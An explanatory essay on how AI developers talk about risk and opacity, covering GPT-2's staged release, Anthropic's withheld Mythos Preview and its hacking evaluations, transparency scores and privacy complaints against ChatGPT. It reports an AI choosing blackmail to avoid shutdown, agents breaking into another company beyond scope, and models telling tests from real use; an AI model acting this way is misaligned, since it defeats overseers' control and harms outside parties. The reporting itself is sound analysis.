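In May OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions with outside partners, which partly met the EFF's demand that academics get access. By August it was working with four research institutions. Partners at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from a larger set, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious.

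By November the reasons for caution looked weaker. When the Cornell researchers asked people to score the credibility of the text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91 and the version with 774 million weights, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little to the risk. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had demonstrated that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for ideologies including white supremacy and jihadism. But when OpenAI looked for real misuse, it found no instances, only some discussion of spam and phishing.

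### How much the GPT-2 outcome settles

The outcome supports the critics' factual claims. Anandkumar was right that other groups would soon rebuild the model, and no visible wave of fake news from GPT-2 appeared during the nine months of partial release.

But this finding covered only the smaller models, because OpenAI published it on the day it released the full one. Misuse of this kind is also hard to detect, since a forger who used GPT-2 well would have left little trace. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of text from the full model, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

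Even if GPT-2 was harmless, OpenAI may still have been sincere in February. It had described its own doubts and named the evidence that would affect later releases. It later published findings that made the model look less formidable, including the credibility scores, which a company that only wanted a fearsome reputation would have had no reason to publish. Chollet could reply that OpenAI had already had its headlines by then, and that it chose to brief journalists before researchers. The record best fits a company that acted in good faith about the risk and also enjoyed the coverage. OpenAI's real failing, which the EFF identified, was to publish a list of possible harms with no analysis of how likely each was.

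### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to companies and open-source developers who maintain important software so they could fix their code before other people had similar models.

The danger in this case was hacking. An attacker first has to find a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that can be abused, and then build an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of the computer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed large advances in both skills. They reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when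 a user directed it to.

One example was a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When OpenBSD sends data over the internet, it keeps a list of the pieces the receiving computer has not yet acknowledged. The receiving computer reports a range of pieces that have arrived, and OpenBSD checked the end of that range but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that the 32-bit arithmetic overflowed, and the value would pass as both below one limit and above another. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry on its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on the thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others.

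The researchers compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. Opus had found flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers later repaired, and in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They note that the test copy of Firefox lacked the browser's outer layers of defence, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

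Anthropic also admitted that it could not say for certain how serious the thousands of flaws were, because the model had rated them and people had checked only 198 of the ratings, agreeing exactly with 89 per cent of those. It wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, which "emerged" from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave an ordinary explanation for this, that a model that is better at repairing flaws will also be better at exploiting them, though the claim otherwise sounds like the story of the Google program that taught itself Bengali.

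Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview because of what it said it knew, but most of that was not public. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published digital fingerprints of some of the unreleased documents and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting its flaw to the software's maintainers. A fingerprint lets anyone confirm later that a document has not changed since April, but it does not show what the document contains. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files could even be empty.

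### The objections to the Mythos announcement

The Decoder reported that critics were accusing Anthropic of fearmongering. Two months after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that reporters had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. One of his readers, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier could not know the claim was false without those details.

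Some evidence supported Schneier. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* described tests by Aisle, a security company that uses a mix of AI models to find and repair flaws. Aisle took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, extracted the code that contained them, and gave it to small, cheap models, most of which have public weights. All eight models found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Mythos Preview had discovered and exploited. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of errors.

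Aisle set a far easier task than Anthropic did. Mythos Preview had to search whole programs with little more instruction than to find a vulnerability, while Aisle gave the models it tested the relevant function and some explanation of its context. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

A reader then showed one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Aisle repeated the test with six models, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original code every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired code was safe, and three got it wrong on every attempt. Reporting a flaw in the original code is weak evidence of skill if a model also reports one in the repaired code. Fort took the results as support for his main argument, that the value lies in the system of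 checks around a model. He may well be right, but Aisle also has a commercial interest in that argument because it supports buying what the company sells.

Anthropic's own announcement in April also gave no overall false-alarm rate for its thousands of reports of flaws, although the company could check one common kind automatically by confirming that the program misbehaved. Anyone who has to act on a security tool's warnings needs to know how often they are false.

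On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had reported in open-source projects and rated as high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6 per cent of the reports described real flaws and that 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had said. The severity figure was well below the 89 per cent agreement that Anthropic had reported in April, although the two samples may not be comparable. Anthropic still expected checking to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws, so its claim to have found thousands holds up if its reviewers judged well.

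### What outsiders found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks that involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model had solved any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also put it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

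Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, modelled on industrial equipment. Neither simulated network had defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences.

In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to results quoted in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners had already received this stronger version in April, so the May results don't show that the model improved within a month of its announcement. Some outsiders had been testing an earlier version, which explains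 part of the disagreement about how good the model was.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried to settle the argument in June by collecting the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called equal to Mythos Preview, was two or three months ahead of the trend.

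Epoch AI's results on finding flaws were less clear. Across 21 large organisations, serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. Users' reports on Mythos Preview also varied. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with it in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla compared the model to an elite security researcher but noted that it had found no new kinds of flaw. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

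Anthropic and its critics were therefore partly arguing about different skills. Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws, and the evidence on that point leaves room for doubt. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that its ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it, and the outside evidence for that ability is strong. Schneier could still be right about the publicity. Another reader of his post, Michael MacCartney, remarked that the project and the excitement about it coincided with Anthropic's plans to go public. Few companies in that position would object to a government institute confirming that their product is uniquely capable, because confirmation probably makes the claim better publicity as well as showing that it is true.

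### What holding a model back could achieve

In 2019 OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this term means that someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. The EFF thought the comparison was useless for GPT-2, because no company could fix the public's readiness to believe fake news and OpenAI had set no release date.

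The comparison suits Mythos Preview much better. The flaws are in particular programs, so the people who maintain those programs can use a delay to fix them, though perhaps not fast enough. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects by 22 May, and that 75 of them had patches. Schneier found the small number of repairs "weird". Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent, that its count probably missed some repairs, and that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overwhelmed. Some had asked it to slow down. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the head start helped open-source projects less than it helped a company such as Mozilla.

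Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe. This would count heavily against Anthropic if the two models were equally good at building exploits, but Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better. The lack of a catastrophe also did not show that the danger was imaginary, because a warning that prompts companies to fix their software makes the predicted attacks less likely.

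On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly stronger than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Two days after the release, Epoch AI still wrote of wide availability as a future event. It expected that software makers would then have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

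## How "black box" talk can hide what is known

Anthropic knew the details of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and it told the public that it was withholding most of those details until the software's makers had fixed the flaws. When a company calls its model a black box, it is harder to tell whether the company has no answer to a question or has one and prefers not to share it.

Critics argue that AI companies benefit when people confuse what nobody knows about a model with what its developer won't disclose. Researchers cannot yet explain most of the answers a large model gives. But a company that declines to name its training data chose that data and could publish a list of the main sources. Someone who believes that nobody understands AI may assume that nobody could supply the list either, and stop asking for it. A company can mystify the public in this way without saying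 anything false.

### Secrecy, technical illiteracy and scale

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. Another is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code or machine learning papers. The third is machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates.

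OpenAI has withheld information that it certainly has, such as who provides its computing. In 2024 it told the compilers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what AI companies disclose, that it used Microsoft Azure. When the same question came up about a newer model in 2025, OpenAI disclosed nothing, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

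The Bengali story is an example of technical illiteracy. Google's paper on PaLM gave the share of Bengali in the training text, so the information was public when 60 Minutes told viewers that the program had never trained on the language. Margaret Mitchell knew where to look and what the figure meant, but few viewers would have.

When a developer cannot explain why its model called two medicines safe together, the obstacle is the model's scale. Its engineers can read the code, and nobody is withholding information from them.

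Disclosure addresses secrecy and interpretability research addresses scale, but neither does much for technical illiteracy, which calls for expert intermediaries such as Mitchell. When a chief executive says that nobody fully understands the company's models, the statement is about scale and does not justify keeping quiet about anything else.

### Understanding a system without explaining its mechanism

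Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, denied that any computer system is wholly inscrutable. He argued that people who put a system to use have decided that it is good enough for some job and must have had reasons, which anyone can ask for without knowing how the calculation works. In his view, calling the machine unknowable is a category error, because it moves the question from the people who chose the tool to the tool itself.

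Kroll borrowed a distinction from logic, where a person can define a set by a rule for membership or by a list of its members. Similarly, a person can understand a system through its design, by learning what the makers wanted, who set the requirements, which alternatives the makers rejected and why, and how they checked the result. A person can also understand it through its record, by collecting its inputs and outputs and finding out what happened to the people it affected.

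A lender's model might learn, for example, that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. A reviewer who knows that clothing is one of the inputs can tell, without tracing the arithmetic, that the lender should reject the model, since good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and applicants could dress up to get a loan.

Kroll's example of a record is COMPAS, a tool that helps officials decide on bail by scoring how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's error rates by race and found that it wrongly rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The disparity follows mathematically from the local arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. The audit therefore uncovered a choice that officials could debate, and it did so without explaining any single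 score.

The law professor Frank Pasquale had made a similar argument in 2016, using the lending company Affirm as an example. When asked why Affirm had made a particular loan, its chief executive answered, "I wouldn't know." The company's mathematical model had predicted that the borrower would probably repay. Its lawyer added that Affirm wanted to avoid a tool that looked neutral but had an unequal impact, so the company meant to monitor the overall effect of its loans even though it could not explain this one. Pasquale thought that talk of infinite complexity served to deflect regulation. Even if no one can understand a system, he wrote, people can inspect its input data, restrict where companies use it, and set standards for its results.

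Kroll was harsher, calling it malpractice to deploy a system that nobody can adequately examine. He said that treating its effects as unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. But he did not think publishing code and data was the answer, since an outsider could have both and learn little about why the makers built the system that way. He also distrusted systems that explain their own outputs, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation, and people tend to believe machines. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) reached a similar position in *Transparency as design publicity*, proposing to explain an algorithm by its goal and a measure of how well it achieves that goal.

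### Interpretability and transparency

Kroll was writing before chatbots became popular. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) applied a related argument to them. He stressed that interpretability is different from transparency, by which he meant a company publishing its own decisions. This requires no scientific breakthrough. The decisions include the training data, the standards used to assess that data, any changes the company makes to a user's text before or after the model processes it, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words.

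Elon Musk promised that his company's chatbot, Grok, would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". According to Salvaggio, Grok was a standard language model with a line in its system prompt that told it to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary ("based" is slang for boldly unconventional). Someone puzzled by Grok's opinions could have found an explanation by reading that line, without years of studying the model's weights.

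In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that outsiders have good reason to worry about this. Salvaggio considers the admission accurate in context, because the essay is about research into the connections inside a network. He objects to similar admissions in other contexts. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why the universe is such that a program becomes intelligent if given enough computing power and data, Amodei answered that "we still don't know". In Salvaggio's view, Amodei was treating as unexplained something that had not happened, since no program had become intelligent.

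That criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, because models do improve with more computing power, as the international review found, and a scientist can admit to not knowing why. It was Patel who called the result intelligence. But Amodei did not challenge the word, and readers of the exchange could easily conclude that only the cause was in doubt, not whether the result was intelligence.

Salvaggio's main example is an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was cheating on his wife. Anthropic had written the scenario so that the model could either blackmail him or accept the shutdown, and the model chose blackmail in 84 per cent of its responses. Axios reported the experiment and reminded readers that the inner workings of such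 models are a black box. Salvaggio answers that the scenario explains the result. In another experiment, researchers told the same model to act boldly in service of its values, and it wrote to the authorities about fraud in a fictional drug trial. He thinks that in both cases the model was producing text that suited the story, not making a moral decision.

Salvaggio could make this argument because Anthropic had described the set-up, including that the model had only two options. OpenAI had left such details out of its account of the TaskRabbit test. Anthropic disclosed the facts that make the blackmail result less mysterious, so the coverage of that case is a poor example of a company hiding what it knows.

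Salvaggio goes too far when he writes that whatever appears most often in the data also appears most often in the model's text. This is a reasonable first guess about a model that has only learned to continue text. But it cannot explain how Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that had gone unfixed for 27 years, because no one had described the flaw for the model to copy.

### What full disclosure would leave unexplained

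If a developer published all of its training data, the rewards it used and every instruction it gave the model, outsiders could explain some of the behaviour that companies now call surprising. The audit of PaLM shows roughly how far this might go. Briakou and colleagues searched the training data and, without examining the model's weights, explained part of its ability to translate. But the translated sentence pairs they found there mattered much less to the larger of their test models, and its remaining skill still needed an explanation.

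Disclosure would also help outsiders assess the claim that Mythos Preview's hacking ability "emerged" without explicit training. The training records would show how many security exercises Anthropic had given the model and how closely they resembled real attacks. Outsiders could then judge whether the ability should have been expected. They would still not know how the model recognised the OpenBSD flaw, or which flaws it would find next.

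The attack on Hugging Face is even harder to explain. The agents' instructions would confirm that nobody had told them to break into another company, and the rewards might show that training had favoured a correct answer however the agent obtained it. Neither would fully explain why an agent went ahead with the exploit after writing that it was out of scope. Before the attack, OpenAI already had the training data, rewards and instructions that critics want published, yet it evidently did not foresee what its agents would do. This is the strongest reply to critics who think that "black box" is only a cover for secrecy.

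Critics can answer that a company may hold records it has not studied. Google had PaLM's training data when Sundar Pichai made his claim about parallel sentences, but the audit that cast doubt on the claim came the following year. An outsider with access to the data would have had more reason than Google to check.

Kroll's approach also works less well on these models than on credit scores. A credit score has one purpose, and its makers can specify what counts as serving it well. Users decide what a general chatbot is for after its release, so the developer cannot state every requirement in advance. Kroll would probably answer that a company selling a product for every purpose takes on a duty to test it for many of them, and to restrict it where testing falls short. That is a good answer about responsibility, and Anthropic more or less followed it when it limited access to Mythos Preview,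 but it does not establish what the model can do.

Studying a system's record also depends on the system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. COMPAS could not detect an audit, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than it used to be. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they accumulate only after release, and the developer holds most of them.

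### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how secretive AI companies are. Its third edition, published in December 2025, was still the current one when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) discussed it in October 2026. Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no criteria and gave each company one point for every criterion it met. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its tests, and 36 its use after release.

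The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their leading model, and seven agreed. One that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote reports on six more companies from public documents. Two researchers scored every criterion separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The team then sent the results to the companies, whose corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost 10 points.

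| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of about 41, compared with 58 the year before and 37 in 2023. The 17-point drop exaggerates the decline, because the researchers replaced 55 of the criteria, adapted 36 and kept only 9, making several stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged about 22 points. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell from an average of about 55 to 49. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74 to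 30 per cent, and companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others.

Even so, some of the decline is real. Besides OpenAI's silence about its computing provider, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had reported a year earlier as 1.2 trillion tokens. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2.

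When companies left one of the index's questions unanswered, they had nearly always chosen to withhold the information, and they rarely claimed not to know it. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. Google declined 30 and sometimes gave reasons, such as the risk that rivals could reverse-engineer its models or that attackers could plant harmful material in its training data. Only a few of its reasons, such as the lack of a standard way to measure environmental effects, were about the difficulty of finding out. The index mainly covers things a company can know, and it doesn't cover how the weights produce an answer, so it measures how much companies withhold rather than how much they don't understand.

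Some of those choices have reasonable grounds. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) weighed four objections to full transparency: publishing data can violate privacy, publishing an algorithm can help people cheat it, companies can lose their competitive edge, and the public may gain little because complex systems stay opaque anyway. He concluded that, for now, only oversight bodies should see everything. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their data. This explains the companies' silence but hardly justifies it, since the people suing want to know whether their work was used.

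### What a developer could publish today

IBM scored 95 on the index, so it is possible to publish most of the information it covers. IBM may risk less by disclosing it than OpenAI or Google would, because it sells mainly to businesses that want reassurance about data, and its models are not among the most advanced. The table lists what any developer could disclose without learning more about how its model works.

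| Subject | What a developer could publish | What companies did in the 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The main sources of each type (public, licensed, taken from users, written by hired workers, generated by models), the total size and the mix of languages | Five of the 13 gave the size; only IBM named its licensed sources |
| Instructions | The system prompt, the rules for what the model should refuse, and the guidance for hired workers who write training examples | They earned 67 per cent of the points for rules on the model's behaviour, including the system prompt |
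| Test results | The questions and code that would let others repeat the tests, and how far the test questions overlap with the training data | Two let others repeat their ability tests, one its risk tests; none disclosed the overlap |
| Incidents | Security breaches, misuse and a summary of users' complaints | They earned 43 per cent of the points for monitoring after release, including incident reports |

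A model trained on the test questions, or on something close to them, may be reproducing memorized answers. If a company publishes an impressive score without checking for this overlap, buyers cannot tell whether the score reflects ability or memory.

One criterion is whether a developer lists the abilities it deliberately trained its model to have. According to the scores, seven companies did this, but Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did not. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell which abilities emerged unexpectedly and which the company had trained for.

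More recent evidence suggests that little has changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen prominent models that their developers describe as open. None came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. But a public consortium in Switzerland released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that developers can disclose all three if they are willing.

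### Unknown dangers and known harms

Salvaggio also says the myth of the black box feeds fears of doom, which "can redirect concerns from real people to hypothetical systems". The AI Now Institute argued much the same about warnings of human extinction. On this account, a company speaks of dangers that nobody can foresee, reporters cover them because they are dramatic, and officials spend time on them. People already harmed by AI, for example through a biased score or a false accusation, then wait longer for help.

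AI already causes many harms that could be neglected. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The incidents range from misuse to faulty output, and some of the rise must come from wider use and better reporting.

The transparency index allows a rough check on whether companies talk about unknown dangers instead of disclosing known ones, but it doesn't measure how that talk affects their audience. If the talk did replace disclosure, the companies that warn most should disclose least about risk. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have made some of the most prominent warnings, each earned 60 per cent of the points for risks, compared with an average of 32 per cent, and 80 per cent of the points for measures to reduce risks, compared with an average of 37 per cent.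 Meta earned 20 per cent for risks and zero for measures to reduce them.

OpenAI and Anthropic scored much lower on disclosing how they build their models. Neither earned more than 3 of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs, and neither disclosed the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Many current grievances against AI companies concern these inputs, including those of writers whose work went into the training data and workers who produced examples for it. The two companies tell the public a fair amount about what their models might do but little about what went into them. This fits a narrower version of Salvaggio's charge, in which the warnings are candid but cover only part of the subject. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and any developer facing copyright suits has a motive for silence unrelated to its warnings.

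Disclosure scores cannot settle how such talk affects the public and legislators. People can worry about two things at once, and someone alarmed by a rogue agent may become more willing to support regulation of credit scoring. The charge of distraction is more plausible for newsrooms and legislatures, because a front page has limited space and a committee can hold only so many hearings.

The line between hypothetical and real dangers has also become harder to draw since Salvaggio wrote in June 2025. He could fairly describe the blackmail as a staged scene with a fictional engineer, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company. Ordinary incidents can also be hard to explain. Help Net Security notes that a model's output may change with the wording of a request or the conversation before it, which makes failures hard to reproduce. An investigator who wants to know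 why a chatbot gave one customer harmful advice would need the company's records, and might still need interpretability research to explain what they show.

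## Who is blamed when no one can explain the model

A customer harmed by following a chatbot's advice will want someone to answer for it. If the developer replies that nobody can explain why the model gave that advice, the customer may have no one to blame. Critics who accuse developers of shifting blame say that admissions of ignorance lead the public to treat a company's failures as accidents.

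A company's engineers may really be unable to explain why their model went wrong. Whether the company escapes blame depends on how regulators, courts and the public respond.

### Bugs and scapegoats

People worried about this long before language models. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described large programs that no one understood any more because many people had written and patched them over the years. Organisations still used them to make decisions, and Weizenbaum feared that if nobody could state the rules behind a decision, nobody would feel responsible for it.

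With enough time, a team could have read the code of Weizenbaum's programs and explained what it did. Nobody can do that with the weights of a large language model, so developers who excuse themselves today by saying they don't understand their model are more likely to be telling the truth.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum analysed how computers get in the way of accountability. She started from the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault, and described four things that hide who caused a harm or who was at fault. So many people work on a program that it is hard to find the one whose decision did the damage. Developers call errors "bugs" and treat them as natural hazards. Companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for it in the terms of service. People also blame the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper,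 Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applied her analysis to machine learning.

Nissenbaum thought that once people find one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part humans played in it. She likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death, but it has no intentions, so it makes no sense to hold it responsible. She expected that some of the people involved would fail to come forward out of "genuine puzzlement" and others to escape blame.

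Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 account of software bugs comes closest to what AI developers say now. Programmers presented bugs as an unavoidable "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Cooper and colleagues point out that the errors considered unavoidable change over time. When better tools for finding an error appear, a programmer who misses it looks negligent. They also think machine learning can make errors easier to excuse, because a statistical system will always make some mistakes. Calling an error a bug may have been an obvious dodge in 1996, but a developer today can argue more plausibly that errors are part of the method.

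### An error rate that somebody chose

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that detects skin cancer and is right 94 per cent of the time. A clinic that uses it on 1,000 patients should expect about 60 wrong results. If there are 60, the developer can tell a patient whose tumour was missed that the program is working as promised. If there are 150, the developer can say that the program has a bug. Both answers sound reasonable, and a developer can switch between them to suit the complaint.

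Neither answer deals with the people who decided that 94 per cent was good enough, or who failed to notice when the program fell below it. An error rate results from people's decisions about which examples to collect, how long to keep improving the program and when to sell it. Chance also affects performance. Changing the order of a tumour detector's training examples can noticeably change how well it performs. A developer could blame a missed tumour on bad luck, but a developer that knows about this effect can train the program several times and compare the results.

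The maker of a general chatbot usually can't quote an accuracy figure like 94 per cent, because users ask the chatbot about everything. A company that doesn't know its error rate can't excuse a mistake as falling within it. But if the company never promised a standard, it is also harder to show that the product fell short.

Engineers do not always make these excuses. Cooper and colleagues note that when researchers found programs treating groups of people unequally, most traced the problem to the training data and looked for ways to correct it, though they could have called it an inherent feature of machine learning. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS bail tool, was an exception, answering ProPublica's findings about race by pointing out that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict. Northpointe was right about the mathematics, but Cooper and colleagues consider this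 answer a way of scapegoating the system.

### A wrong date of birth

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It also lets people see what a company holds about them, learn where it came from and demand corrections. On 29 April 2024 the Vienna privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT made all of this impossible. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identified the complainant as Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb.

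According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date for a man's birthday instead of telling users it did not know. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was not possible. It could block answers to questions that mentioned his name, but that would also block everything else about him. It did not tell him what data it had processed, where the data came from or who had received it. OpenAI said that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

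OpenAI's claim that it could not correct Schrems's date of birth is the easiest to defend. The company later told Canadian regulators that training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights and leaves no stored copy of the training data. If that is right, the model has no entry for his birthday that an engineer could edit.

OpenAI's silence about sources is harder to excuse, because a company can keep records of the data it collects. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, made this point when the group filed the complaint. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) contains OpenAI's answer to a similar request from another person, who had complained in the Netherlands. OpenAI wrote that its training data does not link information to particular identities and that it has no index like a search engine's. It could search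 for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no trace of the complainant's, but it admitted that such a search would miss other mentions of the person. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training.

The limit OpenAI described therefore came partly from its own choices. Nobody knows how to read a birthday out of a model's weights, but people have been indexing text for centuries. An index of everyone named in trillions of words would be expensive, and it would create its own privacy risk because it would amount to a file on millions of people. Those are fair reasons not to build one, but they do not show that OpenAI could not. The Irish regulator never ruled on the point. It treated the complaint as settled after the complainant did not reply to its last letter.

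Four Canadian regulators ruled on OpenAI's explanations. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI told them that "untraining" a model to forget a person is not currently feasible. When OpenAI can verify that information belongs to the person who complains, it adds the information to a blocklist that keeps it out of answers. Someone with a common name may learn only whether that name appears in the training data.

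The regulators accepted that the technical difficulties were real but still found that OpenAI had broken the rules on access and correction. They reasoned that OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information, some of it sensitive, without doing enough to limit what it took in, so it could not use the difficulty of sorting through it as an excuse. They also found that OpenAI had checked its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never assessed how accurate they were about people. OpenAI could have measured this before the release without being able to explain how the models work. Kroll had argued in general terms that responsibility lies with the people who decide a system is good enough to use, and the regulators applied much the same principle to OpenAI.

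OpenAI disagreed with the findings but promised changes, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). OpenAI also said it had since made ChatGPT search the web before answering questions about a person. The federal regulator agreed that this reduces the risk of errors and considered the accuracy complaint conditionally resolved. OpenAI thus reduced a problem it could not fix inside the model by changing the product around the model.

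Another complaint shows how hard it can be even to say what a company should correct. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that the invented story included true details of his life. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output. By then ChatGPT could search the internet and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb said that the false information remained in the system. But if the model made the story up as it wrote, there may never have been a false record to delete, only a tendency to produce such stories, and OpenAI could not easily show that the tendency had gone.

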